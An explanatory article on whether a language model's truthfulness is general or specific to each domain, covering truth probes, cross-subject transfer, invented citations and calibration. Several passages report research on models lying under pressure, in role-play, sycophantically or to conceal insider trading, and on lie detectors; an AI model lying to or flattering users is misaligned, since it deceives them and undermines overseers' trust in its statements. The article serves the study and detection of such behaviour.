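# Is a language model's truthfulness general or specific to each domain?

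## What would it mean for a model to be truthful in general?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, then train it further to behave as an assistant. People ask these assistants about medicine, law, history, programming and their private lives, and some of the answers are false. Truthfulness is the tendency of a model's statements to be true. It is an open question whether that tendency is general or specific to each domain. A model that is right about capital cities might be right because of something that also governs its answers about politics and arithmetic, or only because it has learned capital cities well.

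Whether truthfulness is general matters because nobody can check a model on every question. Developers test it on questions whose answers they know and then rely on it where they don't, which is reasonable only to the extent that its truthfulness carries over from the first kind of question to the second.

### Knowing, representing and saying

A false answer can come from ignorance, from dishonesty, or arguably from neither. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, keep the causes apart with three definitions, each a rule about any statement S:

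- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

A model will say only true things if it says only what it believes and its beliefs are true. Truthfulness therefore depends on both honesty and knowledge, and a model could have either one in some domains but not in others. For example, a model that often makes false statements about medicine may be completely honest about the subject but have mistaken beliefs.

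These formulas rely on the word "believes", but philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. A more modest wording is enough for most purposes. A model is honest when it says what it represents as true, whether or not it is correct, and it lies when it says something it represents as false. Applying this wording still requires some way to find out what the model represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say anything else. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into what a system assesses as true.

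Suppose a model is asked whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year, and it answers no. It may never have learned the fact, perhaps because its training text was all medieval. In that case the model is ignorant rather than dishonest. If it presents the answer as fact, the answer is a hallucination, which is a false or invented statement, usually made without any sign that the model represents it as false.

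A different model might answer that the Earth orbits the Sun when asked neutrally, but deny it when instructed to write for a publisher of leaflets against Copernicus. The denial would contradict knowledge the model has. Ren and colleagues built a benchmark to test for this, with 1,500 examples that each pair a prompt giving the model a reason to lie with neutral questions on the same point. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

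The third possibility is that the model is speaking within a story. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to play a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer and asked them this question. In character, the models deny that the Earth goes around the Sun, though as plain assistants they affirm it. They still have the knowledge, and nobody need be deceived. It is unclear whether the model's internal representation marks the denial as false throughout or shifts to the astronomer's view. Von Klinski and colleagues count the denial as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant would say, and a user who reads it gets the same false content either way. Ren and colleagues leave obvious role-play out of their benchmark because it may not involve genuine deceit. Both choices are defensible, but a lie detector's score will depend on which one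 the tester makes.

Evans and colleagues also include calibration in a broad sense of truthfulness. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence, stated or measured, and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters for comparing domains because a model that is often wrong about tax law but expresses low confidence in its answers is much better than one that is wrong equally often but expresses high confidence.

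### Reading truth from activations

Researchers look at a model's internal computations to find out what it represents, as opposed to what it outputs. A model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and transforms the result, so the vector at a sentence's last token can reflect the whole sentence. These vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Like many others, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measure activations at the last token in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

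A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes an activation vector and outputs a verdict. The usual kind is linear:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, b shifts the total up or down, and σ converts it into a probability between 0 and 1 that the sentence is true. With only two dimensions, w = (2, −1), h = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels on a set of sentences already known to be true or false. The weights w form an arrow in the space of activations, called the truth direction, and the further a sentence's activation lies along it, the higher the probability. A simpler method needs no fitting and draws the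 arrow from the average activation of the false sentences to the average of the true ones.

Researchers train such probes either to tell true statements from false ones or to predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took the first approach, giving models finished sentences to process, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and training probes to tell which were true. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, took the second. They had a model answer questions and another model grade the answers, then trained a probe to predict the grade from activations at the end of each answer. This second kind of probe may detect confidence or the difficulty of the question as much as truth.

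Judging whether statements are true is related to predicting whether a model's own answers are correct. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on factual statements could also filter out false answers from a batch the model had generated. But probes that predict a model's own correctness also need to be compared with predictions from the written answer alone, since the error may be visible there. In one experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten surface features of the written answer, such as its length and format, beat probes on the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model by 12 to 13 points. The models tested there tended to fail by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Lie detectors also work on the model's own output, but they have to predict whether the model contradicted what it represents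 as true, so an honest mistake is labeled honest.

The standard score for all these probes is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case (a true sentence, say) higher than a random negative one. If two true sentences score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

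A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 ranks in reverse but still carries information, since flipping the sign of a probe that scores 0.1 produces one that scores 0.9. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe fitted to the ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the rival conversations, while a probe fitted to both kinds scored 1.000 on the same rival activations. The true bit and the expected answer always match with allies and are opposites with rivals, so labels from the ally conversations cannot show which of the two the first probe tracks. The prompt stated the bit outright, so the second probe may only have been reading a stored copy of it. Flipping the sign also requires knowing that the ranking has reversed, which takes labelled examples from the new domain.

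The AUROC also doesn't indicate what threshold to use for flagging lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. One probe ranked these lies well but caught none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

### Four ways to draw a domain

Most people would take "domain" to mean subject: geography, chemistry, politics. The research literature also draws the lines in three other places.

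Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, divide statements by whether they are true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), true in a fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), or empirical, logical or ethical truths. Azizian and colleagues divide by task, such as recalling a fact or solving an arithmetic word problem. Poulis and colleagues show that the task can change while the subject stays the same. For example, judging whether Paris is in France requires recalling one fact, while judging whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany requires recalling five facts and counting. Al Zami and colleagues divide by kind of lie, such as denying knowledge or concealing insider trading. Another kind is sycophantic lying, in which a model changes the answer it would otherwise give to agree with the user.

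These divisions cut across one another, since a model can flatter a user about chemistry or about tax law. Whether a model's truthfulness counts as general can depend on which division is used. In Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on any one of their five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but that such probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying. That model's representation of truth would count as general across kinds of truth but not across kinds of lie.

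### One truthfulness, many, or a mixture

There are three hypotheses, however the domains are drawn. The simplest is that truthfulness is general, meaning that a model has a single internal representation of truth for every domain and a single disposition to say what that representation marks as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call the representational half of this "uniformity" and use the term strictly. A model that stored truth along the same line for all subjects but reversed the sign for some would not be uniform, because a reader would need to know the subject to decode the answer.

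The opposite view is that a model has a separate reliability in each domain, each with its own representation and habits of speech, and that "truthfulness" is only a name for the collection. Azizian and colleagues come close to this view. They found that probes trained on different tasks mostly point in nearly perpendicular directions. The remaining hypothesis is that a model has both general and domain-specific components, and that a probe trained in one domain picks up some of each. The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis of Ying and colleagues is a graded version of this.

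The main test is transfer, meaning how well a probe or a trained behaviour works outside the domain of its training. For probes, researchers usually set out the results as a matrix. Suppose someone trains one probe on statements about geography, another on chemistry and another on politics, and gets these (invented) AUROC scores:

| Trained on | Tested on geography | Tested on chemistry | Tested on politics |
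|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Politics | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The diagonal shows each probe's score on the domain it was trained on. Al Zami and colleagues define a probe's transfer as the average of the off-diagonal cells, which is 0.66 here. If truthfulness were general, all nine cells would be about 0.98. If the model had a separate reliability for each domain, the diagonal cells would be about 0.98 and the rest about 0.50. A mixture of the two would give uneven off-diagonal scores that depend on how much the domains share, and this matrix looks most like a mixture. A defender of separate reliabilities could reply that geography and chemistry are one domain, textbook facts, and that politics is another.

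High off-diagonal scores are weaker evidence of generality than they look. *Rift* (2026) reports such a matrix for a small model's lies about geography, science and history, with a perfect 1.0 in every off-diagonal cell. But every prompt for a lie opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing any probe score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can achieve alone.

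Low scores are ambiguous for a different reason. Suppose that true and false statements differ along two perpendicular directions, g and f. The direction g is general, so true statements sit one unit above the midpoint and false ones one unit below, whatever the subject. The direction f tracks how familiar the wording is. True statements about geography and chemistry also sit one unit up along f, but true political statements sit one unit down because the political set includes many popular myths. Marks and Tegmark found a similar reversal in LLaMA-2-70B, where the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gives to its text was 0.85 for statements about the locations of cities and −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted.

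A probe that joins the averages now points along (1, 1) for geography and (1, −1) for politics. The dot product of these directions is 1 − 1 = 0, so the geography probe gives true and false political statements the same average score, and its AUROC on them is 0.50. If the activations scatter randomly with a standard deviation of one unit in every direction, each probe scores 0.98 on its own subject, and the full results match the matrix above exactly. None of the three probes points along the general direction g alone, although a probe that did would score 0.92 in all three subjects.

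Separate reliabilities would produce the same matrix. Rotating the picture by 45 degrees gives the one they would produce, with geography and chemistry along one axis and politics along another at right angles to it. Training a probe on equal numbers of geographical and political statements doesn't distinguish the hypotheses either. The probe scores 0.92 on both subjects under either hypothesis, because it can add two unrelated directions together. Testing it on a subject absent from the training, such as law, would distinguish them. The pooled probe should score 0.92 on legal statements if truth about law also moves activations along g, and 0.50 if law has a direction of its own.

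## How much does a model's reliability vary by subject?

The simplest way to compare subjects is to ask a model about many of them and count its false answers. The counts vary widely. In one test, about 3% of a model's references in computer vision were invalid, compared with more than half in another branch of computer science. Such gaps are hard to interpret because an error rate depends both on what a model has learned about a subject and on how it responds when it hasn't learned the answer.

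### Invented references

References can be tested in much the same way in every field, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for scholarly references on about 100 topics in four academic fields. Naser requested recent advances in some prompts and the most influential papers in others, and ran each prompt three times. Software searched three bibliographic databases for each of the 69,557 references and scored the best match from 0 to 100, mostly on the title. References scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated.

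The hallucination rate was 26.6% in natural language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Hallucination was more strongly associated with the subject than with the framing of the request, but less strongly than with the choice of model. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.193 for subject, 0.115 for framing, and 0.236 for model.

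Naser's rates for each subject pool all ten models, so they don't show how far any single model varies. But Naser cites an earlier experiment by Linardon and colleagues that tested one model, GPT-4o, on references in mental health, which most people would call one subject. The model fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

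"Hallucinated" is also too strong a word for many of the references that failed Naser's test. Of the references that failed, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 of these, it found 71 to be genuine. Only 6% of the failures resembled no indexed publication. If the databases cover structural engineering less thoroughly than AI, real structural engineering papers will fail the test more often.

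But the subject rates probably understate how often models fail when working from memory. The failure rate was 74.1% for the recent-work framing and 55.0% for the influential-work framing, but only 41.7% for the whole dataset, probably because the dataset also includes prompts in which models chose from a supplied list of papers. The subject rates average about 40%, so they seem to include those easy prompts too.

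In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and checked the titles of the 331,809 references they could extract. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest overall rate of invalid references, 14.2%, but its rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in "Other Computer Science", a leftover category. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 22% overall and reached 97% in digital libraries. The labels are more trustworthy than Naser's because a manual check of 400 references marked invalid confirmed that 392 were invalid.

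The fields may not have been equally hard, though. Each prompt asked for references related to a representative paper, and some of those papers may have been more obscure. The genuine reference that models gave most often was a standard textbook in data structures, but a narrow paper on routing traffic over satellites in networking, where 73% of references were invalid. The prompts also required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references. A model that could recall only four real papers had to invent the rest or list fewer than the prompt required, so these rates measure knowledge much better than willingness to admit ignorance.

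### Why thinly documented subjects go worse

The usual explanation is that training data covers some subjects more than others. A model has many chances to learn a paper's title and authors if thousands of documents mention the paper, and few if only two or three do. Naser points out that AI research appears mostly in free preprints, blogs and conference proceedings, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so their work appears less often online.

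Differences within a field support this. All ten models Naser tested did worse when asked for recent papers, which have had less time to accumulate mentions. Xu and colleagues found that the share of invalid references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Naser also found that 77 to 92% of each model's confirmed references were open access, compared with about half of the published literature. This is weaker evidence because one of the databases used to confirm references covers open-access work especially well, making those references easier to confirm.

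Neither audit measured density directly, and one of Xu and colleagues' results fits the density explanation poorly. Artificial intelligence is among the fields most written about online, yet 57% of references in that field were invalid, twice the rate in computational linguistics. Grok 4 raised the average because all its references were invalid, with titles pieced together from the examples in the prompt, but the average would still be about 54% without it.

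Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the intuition about density into a theorem. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern. The key quantity is the singleton rate:

singleton rate = (mentions of facts that appear exactly once) / (all mentions of facts)

The theorem says that a base model, before any training as an assistant, will make errors at about this rate or higher:

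error rate ≥ singleton rate − corrections

The corrections are small when the training text is large, there are many possible wrong answers and the model is well calibrated. For example, if a fifth of birthday facts appear only once in that text, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts a model saw only once matters because it indicates how many facts the model never saw. Suppose a birdwatcher's notebook has 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once. There are probably many more species in the area, and a standard statistical estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is that the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a species not yet in the notebook.

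Now take two invented subjects, each with 100 million mentions of arbitrary facts in the training text:

| | Well-documented subject | Thinly documented subject |
|---|---|---|
| Facts mentioned once | 5 million | 40 million |
| Facts mentioned five times | 19 million | 12 million |
| Total mentions | 100 million | 100 million |
| Singleton rate | 5% | 40% |

If questions come up in the same proportions as the mentions did, about 5% of those on the first subject and 40% of those on the second will concern facts that were not in the model's training data. The model can only guess at these, and when there are hundreds of possible answers, nearly every guess is wrong. It therefore has an error floor of about 5% on the first subject and 40% on the second, even though it handles unfamiliar questions the same way in both. The floors differ because the same total amount of text is spread more thinly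 across facts in the second subject.

The theorem doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, where a rule settles the answer, and its lower bound on errors can be too low when users ask about rarer things than the training text usually covers. It also doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished assistant, which could say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants keep guessing because most tests reward it. Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining is better. A version of this argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

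### Scoring knowledge and abstention separately

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong. If a model answers c of N questions correctly and i incorrectly, its scores are:

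- accuracy = c / N
- hallucination rate = i / (N − c)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model answered wrongly, partially or not at all. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Their net scores, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, were therefore about 0 and −10.

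No model led in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models also had specialities. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. A model that knows more still doesn't necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and fewer than 5%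 wrongly.

Artificial Analysis charts models' net scores by subject, scaled within each subject from the worst model to the best. The chart can show which model to choose for legal questions, but not whether that model is more reliable on law than on health. A model could also lead in net score on law either because it knows more law or because it abstains more often when unsure.

Comparing a model's raw scores across subjects would also be difficult. Jackson and colleagues kept only questions that were hard for leading models, which may have removed more of the ordinary questions in some subjects than in others. Grading is stricter for some kinds of answers than for others. The grader accepts a first name alone if the question makes the surname obvious, but it marks the software version "1.5" wrong if the reference answer is "1.5.0". Version numbers are much more common in software engineering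 than in history.

Sample sizes shrink quickly as topics get narrower. The public portion of the original benchmark has 600 questions, or about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using it to report results by subject. A model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from 25% to 75% on 14 questions by chance.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests forecasting, reports accuracies for Claude Opus 4.5 ranging from 0% in science and technology (one question) to 100% in social questions (three questions). Even the 36% for cryptocurrency, from 11 questions, is compatible with a true accuracy between about 15% and 65%. The 76% for sports is much more precise because it comes from 83 questions.

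Studies of ordinary conversations have the same weakness. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports that annotators found hallucinations in 31% of 800 answers from real chats, but in 60% of those on mathematics and 60% of those on dates. The answers come from 400 conversations with 25 models, covering 24 topics, an average of 17 conversations each. Agreement between the annotators was only moderate, and the definition of hallucination included answers that ignored the question. The chats date from 2023, so the high rate for mathematics comes from models that newer ones have since surpassed.

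*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found the widest gap, a 37-fold difference in hallucination rates across three domains. It tested models of at most three billion parameters on 50 questions per domain. This gap may be the least informative, because with so few questions it could be due as much to how the questions were written as to the domains.

### Confidence by subject

Calibration can also differ between subjects. The standard measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A value of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

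*I-CALM* (2026) measured the calibration of GPT-4o mini, a small older model, on university-level multiple-choice questions. Calibration was similar in most subjects but notably worse in law and engineering. With one version of the prompt, the calibration error was 0.41 to 0.44 in law and 0.31 to 0.35 in history, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The model was badly overconfident even in its better subjects.

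The method of measuring confidence can change which subject looks worst. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) compared two methods on Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model. One has the model state its confidence in words or numbers. The other asks it whether its answer is true and reads off the probability it gives to "true". The calibration errors were:

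| Questions | Stated confidence | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.218 | 0.133 |
| Mixed academic subjects | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| School science | 0.095 | 0.117 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.372 | 0.089 |

Common misconceptions are by far the worst category under the first method but narrowly the best under the second. A second small model, Gemma 2-2B, also had its lowest error on misconceptions under the second method. These models may have information about when they are repeating a myth but fail to include it in their stated confidence, so the first column doesn't show that they lack this information.

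Some of this unevenness may fade as models improve. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models describe the likelihood of an event in ordinary language. Changing the subject affected the calibration of most models, though in no consistent direction. GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected and scored 0.96, while the next best model scored 0.78. However, one model is weak evidence of a trend, and GPT-5.4 did poorly on a related task about expressing uncertainty.

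Developers can also correct a model's confidence topic by topic. According to *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), this requires questions with known answers that are representative of the domain where people will use the model. These questions are hardest to get when the domain is very broad or nobody has collected the answers.

### Uneven knowledge and uniform honesty

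None of these gaps in accuracy shows that a model is more honest about some subjects than others. In the example of the two subjects, the model guessed in the same way in both, but its lowest possible error rates were 5% and 40%. An entirely honest model could also make more errors about nutrition than about geometry if its training text contained more falsehoods about nutrition. Equal error rates wouldn't show that a model is equally honest about every subject either, since it could make sincere mistakes in one and lie in another.

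Some evidence suggests that a model's ability to judge its own answers is more general than its knowledge. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models on three sets of questions. Every model's accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, but the models' ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones stayed about the same.

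*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to report its confidence accurately, using only mathematics problems. The model knew very few of the answers to obscure factual questions, yet its calibration on them rivalled that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also did well on a measure of whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is nearly always wrong can look calibrated by always reporting low confidence, but doing so wouldn't improve its score on this second measure. So at least part of what makes a model reliable can carry over to a subject in which it knows almost nothing.

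Good calibration is not the same as honesty. The hallucination rate doesn't isolate dishonesty either, even though it leaves out the questions a model gets right, because a wrong answer may be a guess, a sincere mistake or a lie, and all three look the same in the output. Sparse training data can't explain every wrong answer, since a model may also give false answers on censored topics that its training text covers well. Distinguishing guesses, mistakes and lies requires evidence about what the model represented as true when it answered.

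## Does a truth probe trained on one subject work on another?

Probes could supply that evidence, but only if they work on subjects where nobody has labelled the answers. Probes trained on one subject often work on another when the statements are short and factual. For example, a probe trained on comparisons of numbers can tell correct translations of Spanish words from incorrect ones with 97% accuracy. But a probe trained only on sentences without the word "not" can rank false sentences above true ones when both contain "not", and a probe trained on a single set of questions can do no better than chance on others. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old.

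### Early tests on unseen topics

Azaria and Mitchell ran an influential early test in 2023. They fed true and false statements on six topics to two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, and recorded the activations at five layers. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear classifier. As *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes, they held out each topic in turn, training the probe on the other five and testing it on the sixth. This kept the probe from scoring well just by learning something peculiar to one topic, such as which city names tend to appear in true sentences. The probe was roughly 60 to 80% accurate on the unseen topics. The models themselves were at most 56% accurate when shown a few examples and asked directly whether the statements were true.

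Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed uniformity as a requirement for belief, found that these probes failed on statements containing "not". This is worrying because adding "not" changes neither the subject nor the facts that the model needs, so a probe that tracks truth should still work. A probe that tracks whether two words belong together would mark "Paris is not in France" as true, because the sentence still pairs Paris with France.

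Marks and Tegmark investigated this with datasets that each followed a fixed template and used facts the LLaMA-2 models had almost certainly learned, such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the order of two numbers. They plotted the models' activations along the two directions of greatest variation. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true statements separated visibly from false ones, and the axis that separated them for cities also worked for several other datasets. But the axis for statements was roughly at right angles to the axis for their negations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "x is larger than y" was even opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y", though the two shared a direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, these comparisons mostly clustered by surface features,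 such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting plausible text. They trained other probes on nonfactual passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes worked on the Spanish translations, where true sentences are also probable, but did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences are improbable. The models therefore represent something relevant to truth and distinct from plausibility.

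A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark also tried steering, which means changing the activations along a direction to see whether the output changes. They took a direction from statements about cities and their negations, added it to the activations of false Spanish translations, and asked the model to label each translation true or false. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the direction scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true translations scored 0.97. The direction from statements about cities therefore changed how the model judged translations, which is stronger evidence of a shared representation than a probe's accuracy is.

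This evidence isn't conclusive. The direction from the nonfactual passages scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same tests, even though its training data had no truth labels. Some of the effect may come from plausibility, because truth and probability are closely correlated in the translations (0.95).

### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure on negated sentences by proposing that truth moves activations along two directions at once. Their model applies to a set of statements that share a topic and are either all affirmative or all negated:

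activation ≈ set mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, along which truth shifts activations the same way in every sentence. The vector t_P is the polarity-sensitive direction, along which truth shifts activations one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones.

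Suppose that t_G is (2, 0) and t_P is (0, 3), and measure each activation from its set mean. "Oslo is in Norway" is true and affirmative, so τ = 1 and p = 1, and its activation is at (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (2, 3). "Oslo is not in Peru" is true and negated, so τ = 1 and p = −1, and its activation is at (2, 0) − (0, 3) = (2, −3). False sentences sit at the mirror-image points. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences joins the average false sentence, (−2, −3), to the average true one, (2, 3), so it points along (2, 3). The four sentences then score as follows:

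| Sentence | Position | Score along (2, 3) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway (true) | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| Oslo is in Peru (false) | (−2, −3) | −13 | −4 |
| Oslo is not in Peru (true) | (2, −3) | −5 | 4 |
| Oslo is not in Norway (false) | (−2, 3) | 5 | −4 |

The affirmative probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. A probe trained on equal numbers of each gets all four right, because the t_P contributions cancel in the averages, leaving only t_G.

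Whether the affirmative probe fails depends on which vector is longer. If t_P were (0, 1), the probe would point along (2, 1) and give a true negated sentence a score of 4 − 1 = 3, so it would transfer. If the two vectors were equally long, the probe would perform at chance, like the geography probe on political statements in the earlier example.

A real model can behave much like this example. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted the directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite) was −0.415, compared with −0.38 in the example.

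Bürger and colleagues also applied a linear classifier to 52 scenarios in which the model itself told lies, and it was right about 94% of the time. So the general direction, t_G, works on much more than the simple sentences used to find it. But it is "general" only in the sense that it has worked on every kind of sentence tested so far. Probes trained on affirmative sentences also looked general until researchers tested them on sentences containing "not", and t_G could turn out to be a combination of narrower features that stop agreeing on some other kind of sentence.

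Truth and falsehood may also not lie on a single line. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models and found that they weren't exact opposites. They were further from opposite for the probe that generalised better.

### Training on more kinds of data

Many early researchers trained their probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested such probes on eight other datasets, using Llama-2-7B-chat. A probe fitted by logistic regression classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54% of answers from the other datasets. A second probe, which used the difference between the model's average activations on correct and incorrect answers, fell from 77% to 51%, where guessing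 would give 50%. Both probes did worse on the other datasets than asking the model whether the answers were correct, which gave 63%.

Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task. They tested these on the same eight datasets, which covered kinds of task not used in training: answering questions from memory, summarising articles and completing passages. Average accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of averages. Accuracy generally improved as they added kinds of task, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This fits the idea of two directions, because a new kind of example can cancel a misleading feature that more examples of the same kind would leave in place. Ying and colleagues also recovered a general direction by pooling different kinds of truth.

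Seventy per cent accuracy is much better than chance, but it's modest support for a universal direction. Asking the model, with a few examples from other tasks, gave 65% on the same datasets. The best probe beat asking by only about one point in Llama-2-13B-chat, but in Mistral-7B it reached 77%, far ahead of the alternatives. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, logistic regression rose from 69% to 79%. The difference-of-averages probe gained only about one point, which suggests that much of the gain for logistic regression came from quirks of each dataset.

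The 70% is hard to interpret for two reasons. These models don't know the answers to many of the questions, and a probe can't detect a truth that the model doesn't represent, so the figure would underestimate how well the direction carries over. On the other hand, a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising machine-written text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, while the right ones came from the original datasets.

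### Does the direction become more general in stronger models?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues attribute the failure on negated sentences to the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight models. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B or its chat version, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. The type of probe made little difference in the stronger models.

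In the equation, t_P would shrink relative to t_G as models improve. If so, models acquire a single truth direction as they become more capable, and evidence against one in a small model is only weak evidence against one in a large model. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, so a topic that scored 0.51 would count even though the probe would be useless in practice.

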